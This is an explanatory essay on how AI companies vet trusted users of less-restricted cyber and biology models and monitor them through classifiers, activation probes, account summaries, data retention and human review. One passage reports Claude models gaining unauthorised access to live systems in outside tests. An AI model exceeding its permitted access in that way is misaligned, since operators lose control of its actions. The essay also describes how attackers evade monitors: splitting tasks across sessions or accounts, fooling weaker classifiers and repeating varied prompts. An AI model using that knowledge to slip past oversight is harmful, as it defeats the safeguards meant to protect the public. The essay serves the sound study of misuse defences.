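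Checks on individuals are much quicker. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team reviews take longer. A researcher writing for the security site AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved under his own name that afternoon, when the programme still had only one level. This is one person's experience, but approval within hours probably leaves little time to check anyone's background.

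### Stated purposes and signed promises

Both companies ask applicants what they want to do with the model. Applicants can easily invent a purpose, so the answer proves little on its own. It is more useful later, when the company can compare it with what the user actually does. If a firm got access to review its own code but is now probing a hospital's network, a reviewer has reason to ask questions, even if each request looks like ordinary security work.

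Anthropic makes this comparison easier by normally approving only internal use, which means work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research. A firm that wants to serve clients must apply separately for each service. If its staff use Claude to do security work for a customer, the customer may receive only finished results that the staff have reviewed, and may not send requests to the model. Otherwise, people Anthropic had not vetted could use the model through the firm.

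Companies turn applicants' stated purposes into obligations by putting them in a contract. Organisations that apply through OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay edition of its application page, accept a participant addendum. The person who signs must attest that the information on the form is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, after reasonable inquiry. They must also attest that they have authority to sign and have obtained the necessary internal approvals. The organisation must tell OpenAI in writing if any of the information changes, and a false statement or a failure to report a change is a material breach of the contract.

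The organisation must also limit access to staff who have a valid need for it, and allow them to use it only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. It needs OpenAI's written consent to share the approved logins and keys with outsiders or to sell them the model's abilities. If it suspects that someone has used the access without permission or for another purpose, it must notify OpenAI immediately.

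The organisation is responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. If someone uses them in breach of the addendum and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the organisation has to cover the cost, and the limits on liability in OpenAI's ordinary contract do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept such a term. OpenAI can also suspend or end the access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or security.

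These terms give a bank a strong incentive to choose its users carefully and monitor them, because it could lose a great deal from one employee's misuse. They give much less incentive to a criminal who plans to disappear, or to a shell company with no assets. The contract therefore mainly influences organisations that were already fairly good risks. OpenAI says on the form that it does not expect the extra information to prevent all misuse, and that it also relies on its other safeguards.

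### A record on the service

A record of past use is in one respect better evidence than anything on an application form, because the company has observed it directly. Tarre reported that when OpenAI expanded its programme in April, it said access decisions should depend partly on how people use the model. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Because the record keeps growing, a company can correct an early mistake if it shows up before it does serious damage.

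Newcomers have no record with the company. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence of work done elsewhere, such as client references and published research, so a good testing firm can qualify without first using Claude for months.

A good record may also mislead. An attacker can spend weeks asking for help with harmless code, then change course once the safeguards are lighter. If attackers and honest users behave alike during those weeks, the company can't tell them apart by their records. Users under strict safeguards also never have the chance to do what the new access would allow, so their records are weaker evidence of how they would use it. Anyone who steals an account also takes over its good reputation.

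### Trusting someone in one subject

A company can reduce the harm from a bad decision by giving people only the access that their work justifies. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a team allowed to test attacks on a power grid still faces the ordinary restrictions on biology. The biology programme Anthropic announced in June 2026 likewise lifts only the biology and chemistry safeguards, for a small number of researchers from various life science organisations.

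Limiting extra access to a user's own field makes sense because the evidence for trusting someone is specific to a subject. A virologist's years in a laboratory are a reason to answer her questions about viruses, but not to give her an exploit for a web server. If she turns out to be dishonest, or someone steals her account, the limit prevents the account from being used to get extra help with hacking.

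The biology programme has grown slowly. In August, Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. All other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic has since made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted organisations through its verification programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company describes the model as its most capable for both cybersecurity and life science research.

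### Matching questions to credentials

Anthropic divides access by broad subject. In 2025, Evžen Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposed dividing each subject into smaller categories and asking for different credentials for each category. His example of a dual-use question is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might need the answer.

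The company would first work with experts to sort sensitive knowledge by risk. Existing rules tend to cover whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to break these down into specific pieces of knowledge. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for instance, involves knowing how to obtain it, cultivate it, purify it and run the equipment. For each piece, the experts would estimate how often people use it for harmless and harmful ends.

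Next, the company would decide what a user must prove to see each category. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He would use existing checks and certificates where possible, so the company does not have to judge who is a competent virologist.

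While the model is writing an answer, the system would classify the answer and check whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system would refuse and explain which credential is missing. If the system is unsure how to classify the answer, it might let the model finish but log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before the user sees it.

Wybitul considers three ways to sort answers by risk. A company could train a separate model for each level of access, which is hard to trick because the forbidden knowledge is absent, but it might need dozens of models. It could use classifiers of the kind companies already run, although an attacker may be able to fool a classifier that is weaker than the model it checks. Or it could train one model so that its knowledge of a subject such as virology sits in a separate module, and check the user's credentials whenever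 that module becomes active. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would also lose the knowledge inside it. Nobody had built the third when Wybitul proposed it, and he had not tested any of the three for this purpose.

If a company asks for credentials only where its model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some of them get an answer. But Wybitul's proposal is also meant to stop people from splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, each of which a model would now answer. To do that, the company has to require credentials for some knowledge that anyone can currently get from the model.

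He estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses. But the extra checks would fall almost entirely on people who work with pathogens, and some of them would need a credential for most of their requests.

Wybitul leaves several problems open. Some harmful projects may break down only into pieces that legitimate researchers routinely need, so no piece looks risky enough to restrict. Some credentials may be too hard to get, and classifiers will sometimes misclassify harmless answers. Linking people's real identities to their questions also risks surveillance and leaks. He suggests clear privacy policies and privacy-preserving logging, but doesn't work out how these would fit with an audit trail that investigators can use.

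The title's claim that access controls *will* solve the dilemma is too strong. A biosafety certificate shows that someone has learned to handle dangerous material. That makes an innocent explanation for their question more likely, which is better than guessing from the text alone, but it doesn't show why they are asking that question now.

### Honest people refused, dishonest people approved

Any rule for choosing trusted users will turn away some honest people and let in some dishonest ones. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and ten of them intend serious harm. A check that stops nine of the ten but rejects 5% of honest applicants would turn away about 500 honest people and still approve one attacker. When attackers are rare, a check is likely to reject far more honest people than attackers. The share of attackers may well be higher among applicants than among the public, because attackers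 want models with fewer safeguards.

Independent researchers bear much of the harm from the first kind of error. Someone who finds flaws in free software from home may be as skilled and honest as anyone at a large firm, but has no business registration or human resources department. This person can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access at Anthropic, and at most Blue at OpenAI. Both companies give such researchers some of what they need, but not the level meant for writing and testing exploits, which is often how a researcher proves that a flaw is real.

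Deciding whom to trust can be even harder in biology. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company offers special access only to select institutions that have service agreements with it. Wybitul recognised a similar problem with certificates that exist only in some countries. He suggested that companies work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve some people manually. This would help, but someone would have to judge each of those cases without the documents that make other cases easy.

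Anthropic lets an organisation that fails to qualify for a higher tier keep a lower one, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Allowing another try helps a small firm that sent the wrong certificate, but it also gives a dishonest applicant another chance to learn what gets approved.

Wrongly trusting a dishonest person is harder to notice than wrongly refusing an honest one, particularly when the dishonest person works for a trustworthy organisation. A background check may reveal a past conviction, but it cannot predict whether an employee will be angry, in debt or under pressure from a criminal group next year.

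If a company approved 500 organisations with 75 users each, the most that Anthropic normally allows an organisation for Red Team Access, it would have 37,500 users. If one user in 10,000 turned bad, the company could expect about four bad users, even if it had judged every organisation correctly. Anthropic reduces the number of people who could go wrong by letting members of the two higher tiers add only people from the team named in the application. Administrators also count towards its seat limits, and if an organisation that uses the API exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the access until the organisation is back within the limit.

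OpenAI asks more of institutions in biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an institution to declare which precautions it has against threats from its own staff. The listed precautions include channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. The institution should also have a named person who is responsible for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. It has to notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

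A laboratory is in some ways better placed than an AI company to notice a bad employee. Colleagues know what she is supposed to be working on, and may wonder why she has ordered certain materials or started coming in at night. But the laboratory may also be slow to report one of its own scientists, particularly if it could lose its access and have to pay for the damage. Unless OpenAI could see the misuse in the requests themselves, it would be relying on the laboratory to keep a promise it had a reason to break.

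## What does close monitoring of a user involve?

An employer may miss an employee's misuse of a model, or keep quiet about it, so an AI company needs its own way to detect misuse. It can record what each user does, score every request automatically, and consider an account's requests together. People then review the accounts that seem suspicious and decide whether to warn the user, limit or close the account, or tell the authorities.

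### Recording and scoring each request

Requests come through an account or an API key, so the company can record them under a customer's name. It can make this record more informative in a programme with lighter safeguards. OpenAI requires members of Daybreak to use the organisation, workspace and API project named in their approval. Even after approval, the lighter safeguards apply only to requests for which someone turns them on, which should make it easier to see which requests relied on the extra access. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from an approved internet address, so a stolen key is much less useful elsewhere.

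Classifiers check requests and answers in real time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of harm. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering.

Having a second large model check every step of a long hacking task is slow and expensive. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works, and compared it with another language model, Kimi K3, reading the text. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The classifier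 needed one extra GPU and reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 people using the model at once. The harmful examples came from automated attacks and data vendors, so the classifier might do worse against a patient attacker who knows it is there.

### Why checking single requests is not enough

Some requests are harmful only in combination. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Nobody can tell which from one click, but a few thousand clicks on other people's advertisements would show that it was a click farm.

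*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against about thirty targets in which the attackers split their operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

Splitting up a task can also get more help out of the model itself. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested two harmful tasks on nine models. The attempts succeeded 19% of the time when a single prompt contained the whole task, and 37% when each piece went to a fresh session. Some models resisted both approaches about equally well.

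This is a problem for Greenblatt's calculation, in which each harmful request had a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer. If every piece looks like ordinary work, that chance may be close to zero, and the attacker will probably go undetected even after 100 requests. To make a long project risky for such an attacker, a company has to judge the pieces together.

### Building a picture of the account

Anthropic's method for doing this, hierarchical summarisation, began as a way to monitor Claude when it operates a computer for a user. A model first summarises each exchange, sometimes reducing hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) to a few hundred. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any real-world effects. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report describes the kinds of use and possible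 harms, and cites exchanges that people can check. It also assigns a level of harm, which Anthropic uses to decide which reports people should read.

The model's instructions describe known harms and include a request to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. This request led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not described.

When Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the account reports, which they say are harder to assess, although reviewers found them highly reliable. But reviewers read the underlying exchanges only when a report looked suspicious, so they would have learned little about harmful accounts whose reports looked innocent.

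A summary can also leave out a detail that becomes important later. Isak and Dressman propose keeping an inventory of what each user has obtained from the model. Experts first list the components of known attacks. After each session, the system marks any components the user now has and never removes a mark, so weeks of harmless work don't weaken the evidence. It flags the account once the user has a large enough share of the components of any one attack.

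The inventory doesn't depend on the user's stated reasons, which are easy to invent, but it covers only attacks the experts have thought of. An honest web developer might also collect several components of a phishing kit, such as a login page and code for sending email, so a reviewer would still want to know what the developer was supposed to be building.

Both methods follow a single account, but an attacker may use several. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests from different users as they arrive. Once a group contains enough mildly suspicious material, a language model reads that material together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, though this advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew. It added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

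Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts. Its *Clio* (2024) system groups conversations by topic and has revealed several accounts working together to generate spam. Anthropic's investigators look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, and they monitor hacker forums and social media for signs of misuse that the automated systems missed.

### Review and enforcement

A reviewer of computer use at Anthropic starts with the account report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the exchanges it cites and a random sample of the others. The sample is useful because the model selected the cited exchanges, which may give a one-sided impression of the account.

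Reviewers need to know the field. Someone without security experience may not be able to tell an exploit for a test server from one aimed at a working hospital system. Sumers and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was extending the method to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so that experts in those fields could review how people used the model.

After review, Anthropic can warn the user, or suspend or close the account. It can also disable a single tool, as it planned to do for accounts that seemed to be using Claude's computer skills for spam. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations that included use from unsupported countries. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. At roughly 63,000 bans a day, people can have examined at most a small fraction of these accounts in the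 way described above. Close monitoring is much more intensive than the enforcement most users face.

In the most serious cases, the company may go to the authorities. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic stopped the activity in each case and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. All the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

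### What has to be in place first

Close monitoring requires stored records, which helped Anthropic investigate a failure of its own. Over eleven months, the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the failure to a setting meant for internal tests, which turned off both the blocking and the flags that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could scan them later with Claude Sonnet 5. People then read 62 flagged conversations and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. If Anthropic had deleted everything after 30 days, it could have checked only about the last month.

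The company also needs to know that only one person uses each account. Isak and Dressman's inventory assumes that an attacker uses a single user ID, which is more likely if identity checks make a second account hard to get. OpenAI's contract for its cyber programme ties access to specific user IDs, and its rules forbid members from building Daybreak into products for their own customers. Without that rule, requests from thousands of strangers might arrive under one account, and a report on that account would not describe any one person.

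Reviewers can compare a user's behaviour with the purpose the user declared when applying. They also need few enough alerts to read, and the ability to cut off access quickly. Speed matters especially for models that work for hours unaided, because a report on the account written the next morning may come after an attack. For these models, the company still needs classifiers that can interrupt the work.

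OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) says that existing safeguards are sufficient for broad release of its current models, but that models made more permissive for security work need more restrictive deployments.

Anthropic made its own requirements more specific after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests by outside organisations. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now monitor the model continuously and define what it may do. By default, they must run it in an isolated environment without internet access, and they must check the isolation before every test. These precautions protect against a model exceeding its instructions, which can happen even if the company has chosen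 the user well.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect on 9 June 2026. It also covers their successors and applies both on Anthropic's own services and through other companies' clouds. The rule affects organisations that previously had zero data retention, which meant that Anthropic kept none of their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that nothing changes for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept.

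Who keeps the records depends on how the customer reaches the model. Amazon keeps them for customers who use Amazon Bedrock, and Google keeps them for customers who use Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Anthropic keeps them for customers who use the Claude Platform, including through Amazon's cloud. A customer with zero retention on Microsoft's cloud has to create a separate subscription for the Mythos-class models.

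Anthropic promises to use the records only for safety, and not to train new Claude models. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged a conversation. Anthropic logs each access, and the reviewers cannot alter or suppress the log. It deletes the records automatically after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

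Anthropic hopes to detect several kinds of attack this way, including one in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A month of records would make the repetition obvious, and it also helps Anthropic find harmless requests that its classifiers catch by mistake. But a patient attacker could spread a project over several months. The company might keep a short inventory like Isak and Dressman's for longer than the conversations, though customers who object to retention might object to that too.

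### The trouble with zero data retention

Many businesses don't want their AI supplier to store any of their information. Banks, hospitals and law firms often work under strict rules about who may see it. If a supplier stores it, these businesses may have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Days after introducing its retention rule, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that retention "carries real costs for us with customers".

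OpenAI had already restricted such customers in its cyber programme. In April 2026, it warned that access to its more permissive models might come with limits where it could not see how they were used, particularly under zero data retention. It was most concerned about customers who reached its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI might know less about who was making a request and why. Approval for Daybreak still does not include zero data retention.

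In August, OpenAI previewed a way to monitor customers with zero data retention without reading their conversations. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. Either the customer stores the requests, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but cannot see the content. A project with zero retention must now set up this system before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

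Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Software run by Anthropic or a cloud partner examines the customer's records over a rolling period for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November.

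| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Can software compare requests over time? | Who can read a flagged conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention | Nobody at the AI company | No | Nobody at the AI company |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Yes | A few approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage and fully automated review | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |
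| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | Yes | The customer's staff, unless they share it |

Both new systems still need a stored copy. For this reason, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had objected, before Anthropic's announcement, that moving the records to the customer's cloud would not restore zero retention. The move may be enough for a bank worried mainly about outsiders reading its data, but it does not help an organisation that must not create the records at all.

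The new systems are probably good at catching a thief who has stolen a password, or an employee misusing the model, because the customer wants to stop these people too. They are much weaker if the customer is the one misusing the model. Under Anthropic's system, a front company for criminals would receive the alerts about its own crimes and could ignore them.

OpenAI would at least receive a warning and could suspend the account. But many honest members of Daybreak Red write exploits for a living, so a severe alert about exploits could come from their approved work. A reviewer would usually need to know whose system the exploit was for to tell the difference, and that information would stay with the customer. Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's privacy claims when it announced the system, because it had not published the technical details, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety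 Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out.

While Anthropic rolls out its system, it lets some customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work. These customers can also join the Cyber Verification Program, so some users can have both lighter safeguards and no stored records. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and usage rules still apply to exempt customers, and that Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. Even so, Anthropic is relying mostly on having chosen these users well.

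### The privacy objection

Close monitoring means that a company examines many innocent people's conversations to find a few attackers. Those conversations may contain trade secrets or medical problems that users have not told anyone else about. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how a company trains its models, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

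Summaries do not remove this problem. Clio strips out personal details, discards small groups of conversations and has a model check each summary for anything identifying, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output. Anthropic restricts access to its summaries of individual accounts as tightly as access to the original conversations.

The usual reply is that software does most of the reading and people see only what it flags. This is fairly persuasive for trusted users, who applied for extra access, agreed to the conditions and can use a different model for anything sensitive. It is less so for ordinary consumers, who get no extra access in return and whose conversations Anthropic was already keeping before the 30-day rule. A user's consent also doesn't cover everyone whose information appears in a request. If a hospital agrees to monitoring, for example,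 its patients probably haven't been asked.

In the United States, companies have considerable freedom to monitor users. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits access to users' communications, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and protecting the company's own rights and property. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies to establish consent, though critics often question whether this is legally sufficient. A company can give information to the police in response to a proper legal demand, or without one if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. When the paper was written, in March 2025, AI companies had no clear duty to report such threats.

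No single company can stop a banned user from moving to a competitor, but a duty to report would help. US law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse even for customers with zero retention. The law does not require services to search for this material. Courts have upheld the law partly because of this, since the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not those a company chooses to make. The drawback is that a company can avoid having anything to report by not searching.

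The state could instead require AI companies to keep certain records, as it has required of banks since 1970. The Supreme Court upheld the banking law in 1974, noting that it covered specific kinds of transactions and did not let the government see the records without legal process. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the court gave stronger protection to records of where a mobile phone had been. Lower courts have since considered how revealing the data is, how much there is, and whether people can avoid its collection. De Mello Barreto thinks conversations with AI raise concerns on all three points, though least on the last, because people still choose to send each request.

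He therefore suggests limiting any mandate to signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. The law could bar companies from sending unflagged conversations to the government, require deletion after a fixed time, and stop the police from using the data for lesser crimes. Independent boards could check that the monitoring did not gradually expand, and people could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. Anthropic's 30-day rule already includes automatic deletion and a log of human access, but these are the company's own promises, which it can change without asking a court or a legislature.

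## How many users can be watched this closely?

Four full-time reviewers could read everything that about 500 ordinary chatbot users write. They could follow only about 13 users who give an AI agent several long tasks a day. AI monitors let a company cover far more users, but people still have to examine what the monitors flag and decide how to respond. In a large service, nearly all of those flags can be false alarms.

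### The cost of reading everything

Aidan O'Gara, whose post had prompted Greenblatt to write up his scheme, estimated the cost of having people review every request without automated monitors. He assumed that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who paid $20 a month, sends ten requests a day and that a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each. That makes 300 requests and 1.25 hours of reading a month. At a wage of $5 an hour, the reading costs $6.25 per subscriber, and at $15 an hour it costs $18.75, which is nearly the whole subscription price.

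O'Gara also used Google Search as a rough guide to how big an AI service might become. Google handles about 3 trillion searches a year. If a reviewer earning $5 an hour checks 500 searches an hour, each check costs a cent and the total is $30 billion a year, about two-thirds of the annual profit he estimated for Search. That total is on the low side because it allows only about seven seconds per search. At the 15 seconds he allowed for ChatGPT, the bill would be $62.5 billion and Search would make a loss. O'Gara thought a safety-minded company might pay for full manual monitoring, but other companies and their investors might strongly oppose it.

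Greenblatt replied that people need to read only the requests that automated monitors flag as most suspicious. In the Redwood Research post, that share ranged from 0.01% of requests for cybercrime to 1% for biology. At 1%, O'Gara's figure for the monthly cost per subscriber falls to between 6 and 19 cents.

O'Gara agreed that the saving would be real if the monitors could reliably discard the harmless 99%. But attacks on such systems often succeeded in half of all attempts, and sometimes in all of them. Greenblatt thought those attackers had been able to practise, which his bans would prevent. O'Gara then accepted that a model like Claude 2 could probably catch 5% of dangerous requests while flagging one harmless request in a thousand, as Greenblatt's example required. He still worried about models that accept images, which are much harder to defend. Greenblatt replied that some monitors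 could ignore the images and judge only the model's written answer.

### From 500 users to a billion

The table below extends O'Gara's assumptions to services of different sizes. It assumes that a full-time reviewer reads for 160 hours a month.

| Users | Reviewers to read everything | To read 1% | To read 0.1% | To read 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 10,000 | 78 | 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
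| 1 million | 7,800 | 78 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 million | 78,000 | 7,800 | 780 |

The cost per user does not rise as the service grows. A company that read 0.1% of requests from a billion users would pay its 7,800 reviewers about $225 million a year at $15 an hour, or 23 cents per user. So money alone doesn't set a clear limit on the number of users, at least for a chatbot. But a fixed number of reviewers can read less of each person's activity as the number of users grows. The eight reviewers who can read one request in a thousand from a million users could read everything from about 1,000.

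But fifteen seconds is probably far too short for the requests that matter, because the monitors will already have set aside the easy ones. A biologist deciding whether a question about viral proteins is suspicious may want to see the rest of the conversation. If each flagged request takes five minutes, the company with a billion users needs about 156,000 reviewers to read 0.1%. At $100 an hour for specialists, that costs $30 billion a year, and it would be hard to find that many qualified people at any price.

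The same specialists are affordable in a small, expensive service. If a user of Greenblatt's biology service sends 300 requests a month and an expert reviews 1% of them for five minutes each, the review takes 15 minutes and costs $25. Greenblatt wanted to charge about five times the normal price, or $100 for a $20 subscription. He also suggested a fixed monthly fee, because each extra user may bring fixed costs however little they use the model.

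### Agents

These figures are for people who type questions and read the answers. An agent works on a task for minutes or hours, running programs and reading files, so a reviewer has to read a long log to learn what it did. Suppose a user starts 100 sessions a month and a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each. That is 50 hours of review per user a month, 40 times as much as for O'Gara's subscriber. A group of 500 users would need about 156 full-time reviewers. Monitoring would cost $750 per user per month at $15 an hour, or $5,000 at $100 an hour.

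Thirty minutes is also not much time to review a session. A session of 300,000 tokens is roughly 225,000 words, which would take about 15 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Much of it would be code and program output that a reviewer could skim, but an attack could be hidden in that material.

A programme with few organisations may still have many users. If 50 organisations have 75 users each, the programme has 3,750 users, and on the same assumptions the company would need nearly 1,200 reviewers to monitor them all. Some organisations will run agents automatically, day and night, so the number of users would be a poor guide to the number of sessions.

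So even a small cohort needs AI monitors once its members use agents. Anthropic's method summarises each session in a few hundred tokens. If a person can read a summary in a minute, 500 users with 100 sessions each would produce about 830 hours of reading a month, which would take five reviewers instead of 156. If the reviewers read only one report per account and spent ten minutes on it, one part-time reviewer could cover the group.

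The reviewers would then depend on the summaries. If 2% were incomplete, as in Anthropic's check, about 1,000 of the group's 50,000 monthly summaries would leave out something a reviewer needed, and an attacker would try to make theirs one of them.

### What AI monitors add to the bill

A major advantage of AI monitors over human reviewers is that monitoring's share of the total cost can stay about the same when a user switches from chatting to running agents. The monitor has far more text to process, but so does the main model, and the customer pays for the main model's extra work.

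The share depends on the design. Suppose a weak model that costs 2% as much to run as the main one checks all the traffic, and a monitor as expensive as the main model checks 5% of it. Together they add 7% to the cost of running the service. Greenblatt had this kind of layering in mind. To save more, he would apply a random selection of the monitors to each request, which also makes it harder for an attacker to know which ones to fool. The activation classifier that Alfano and colleagues tested costs even less.

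Monitoring takes more compute if the monitor has to interrupt an agent during its work. A monitor that rereads the whole session after each of 100 equal steps processes about 50 times as much text as one that reads it once at the end, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

A monitor that costs little to run can also create a lot of work for human reviewers. If it flags 5% of harmless sessions, the highest rate Alfano and colleagues allowed, 500 users with 100 sessions each a month produce about 2,500 false alarms. If each takes 30 minutes to review, the company needs eight full-time reviewers to dismiss them. With 10,000 users it needs about 156, the same number it would need to read every session from the original 500.

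Greenblatt suggested pausing users who have many requests waiting for review. This limits the harm an attacker can do while reviewers catch up. But when most alarms are false, it also stops honest people from working, and security testers would probably be paused more often than other users.

### Why most alarms are false

A large service has many honest users, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of malicious users and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. On a service with 10 million users, ten of them malicious, it would flag nine malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

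Let *b* be the base rate of malicious users, *t* the share of them the monitor catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The chance that a flagged user is malicious is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *t* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, this chance varies with the base rate as follows.

| Malicious users | Chance that a flagged user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
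| 1 in 500 | 64% |

If one user in a group of 500 is malicious, a flag is right about 64% of the time. This figure is high because the example assumes a base rate 2,000 times that of the larger service, not because the group is small. If the company picked 500 people at random from its 10 million users, the group would almost certainly contain nobody malicious, and a flag would be no more reliable than in the larger service. Vetting makes each flag less reliable, because it lowers the base rate.

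A small group does reduce the number of false alarms. If the 0.1% is a monthly rate, a company with 500 honest users gets about one false alarm every two months. It can spend days on each one and call the customer to ask what the work was for. It can also make the monitor much more sensitive. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 99% of malicious users but flags 5% of honest ones. In a group of 500, that produces 25 false alarms, which would take 50 hours to investigate at two hours each. In a service with 10 million users, it produces 500,000, and the company would need more than 6,000 reviewers to investigate them all in a month.

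A second check by human reviewers reduces the errors but may not remove enough of them. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the malicious users the first monitor flags and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones. They would then confirm about eight malicious users and 100 innocent ones among the 10,009 people flagged in the large service. If the company reported everyone the reviewers confirmed to the police, about 12 in 13 reports would concern innocent people.

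It also matters whether a false positive rate is per user or per request. Greenblatt's 0.1% is per request. If flags fell at random, an honest person who sent 300 requests a month would have a 26% chance of being flagged at least once that month. In practice, flags would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as virologists and penetration testers, whose ordinary work looks dangerous. Programmes for trusted users include many such people, so a false positive rate measured on the general public would probably be much too low for these programmes.

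### Bans, appeals and police referrals

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier. Part of the increase may be due to a broader count rather than more misuse or better detection. Anthropic described the earliest figure as enforcement of its usage policy, while the latest also covers other breaches of its terms and use from unsupported countries.

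Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 after 398,000 appeals, or about 11%. The increase could mean that the automated systems made more mistakes, or that Anthropic became more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals were less than 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, but most banned users never appealed, so the true error rate could be much higher. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 398,000 appeals would have kept about 69 people busy full-time for six months.

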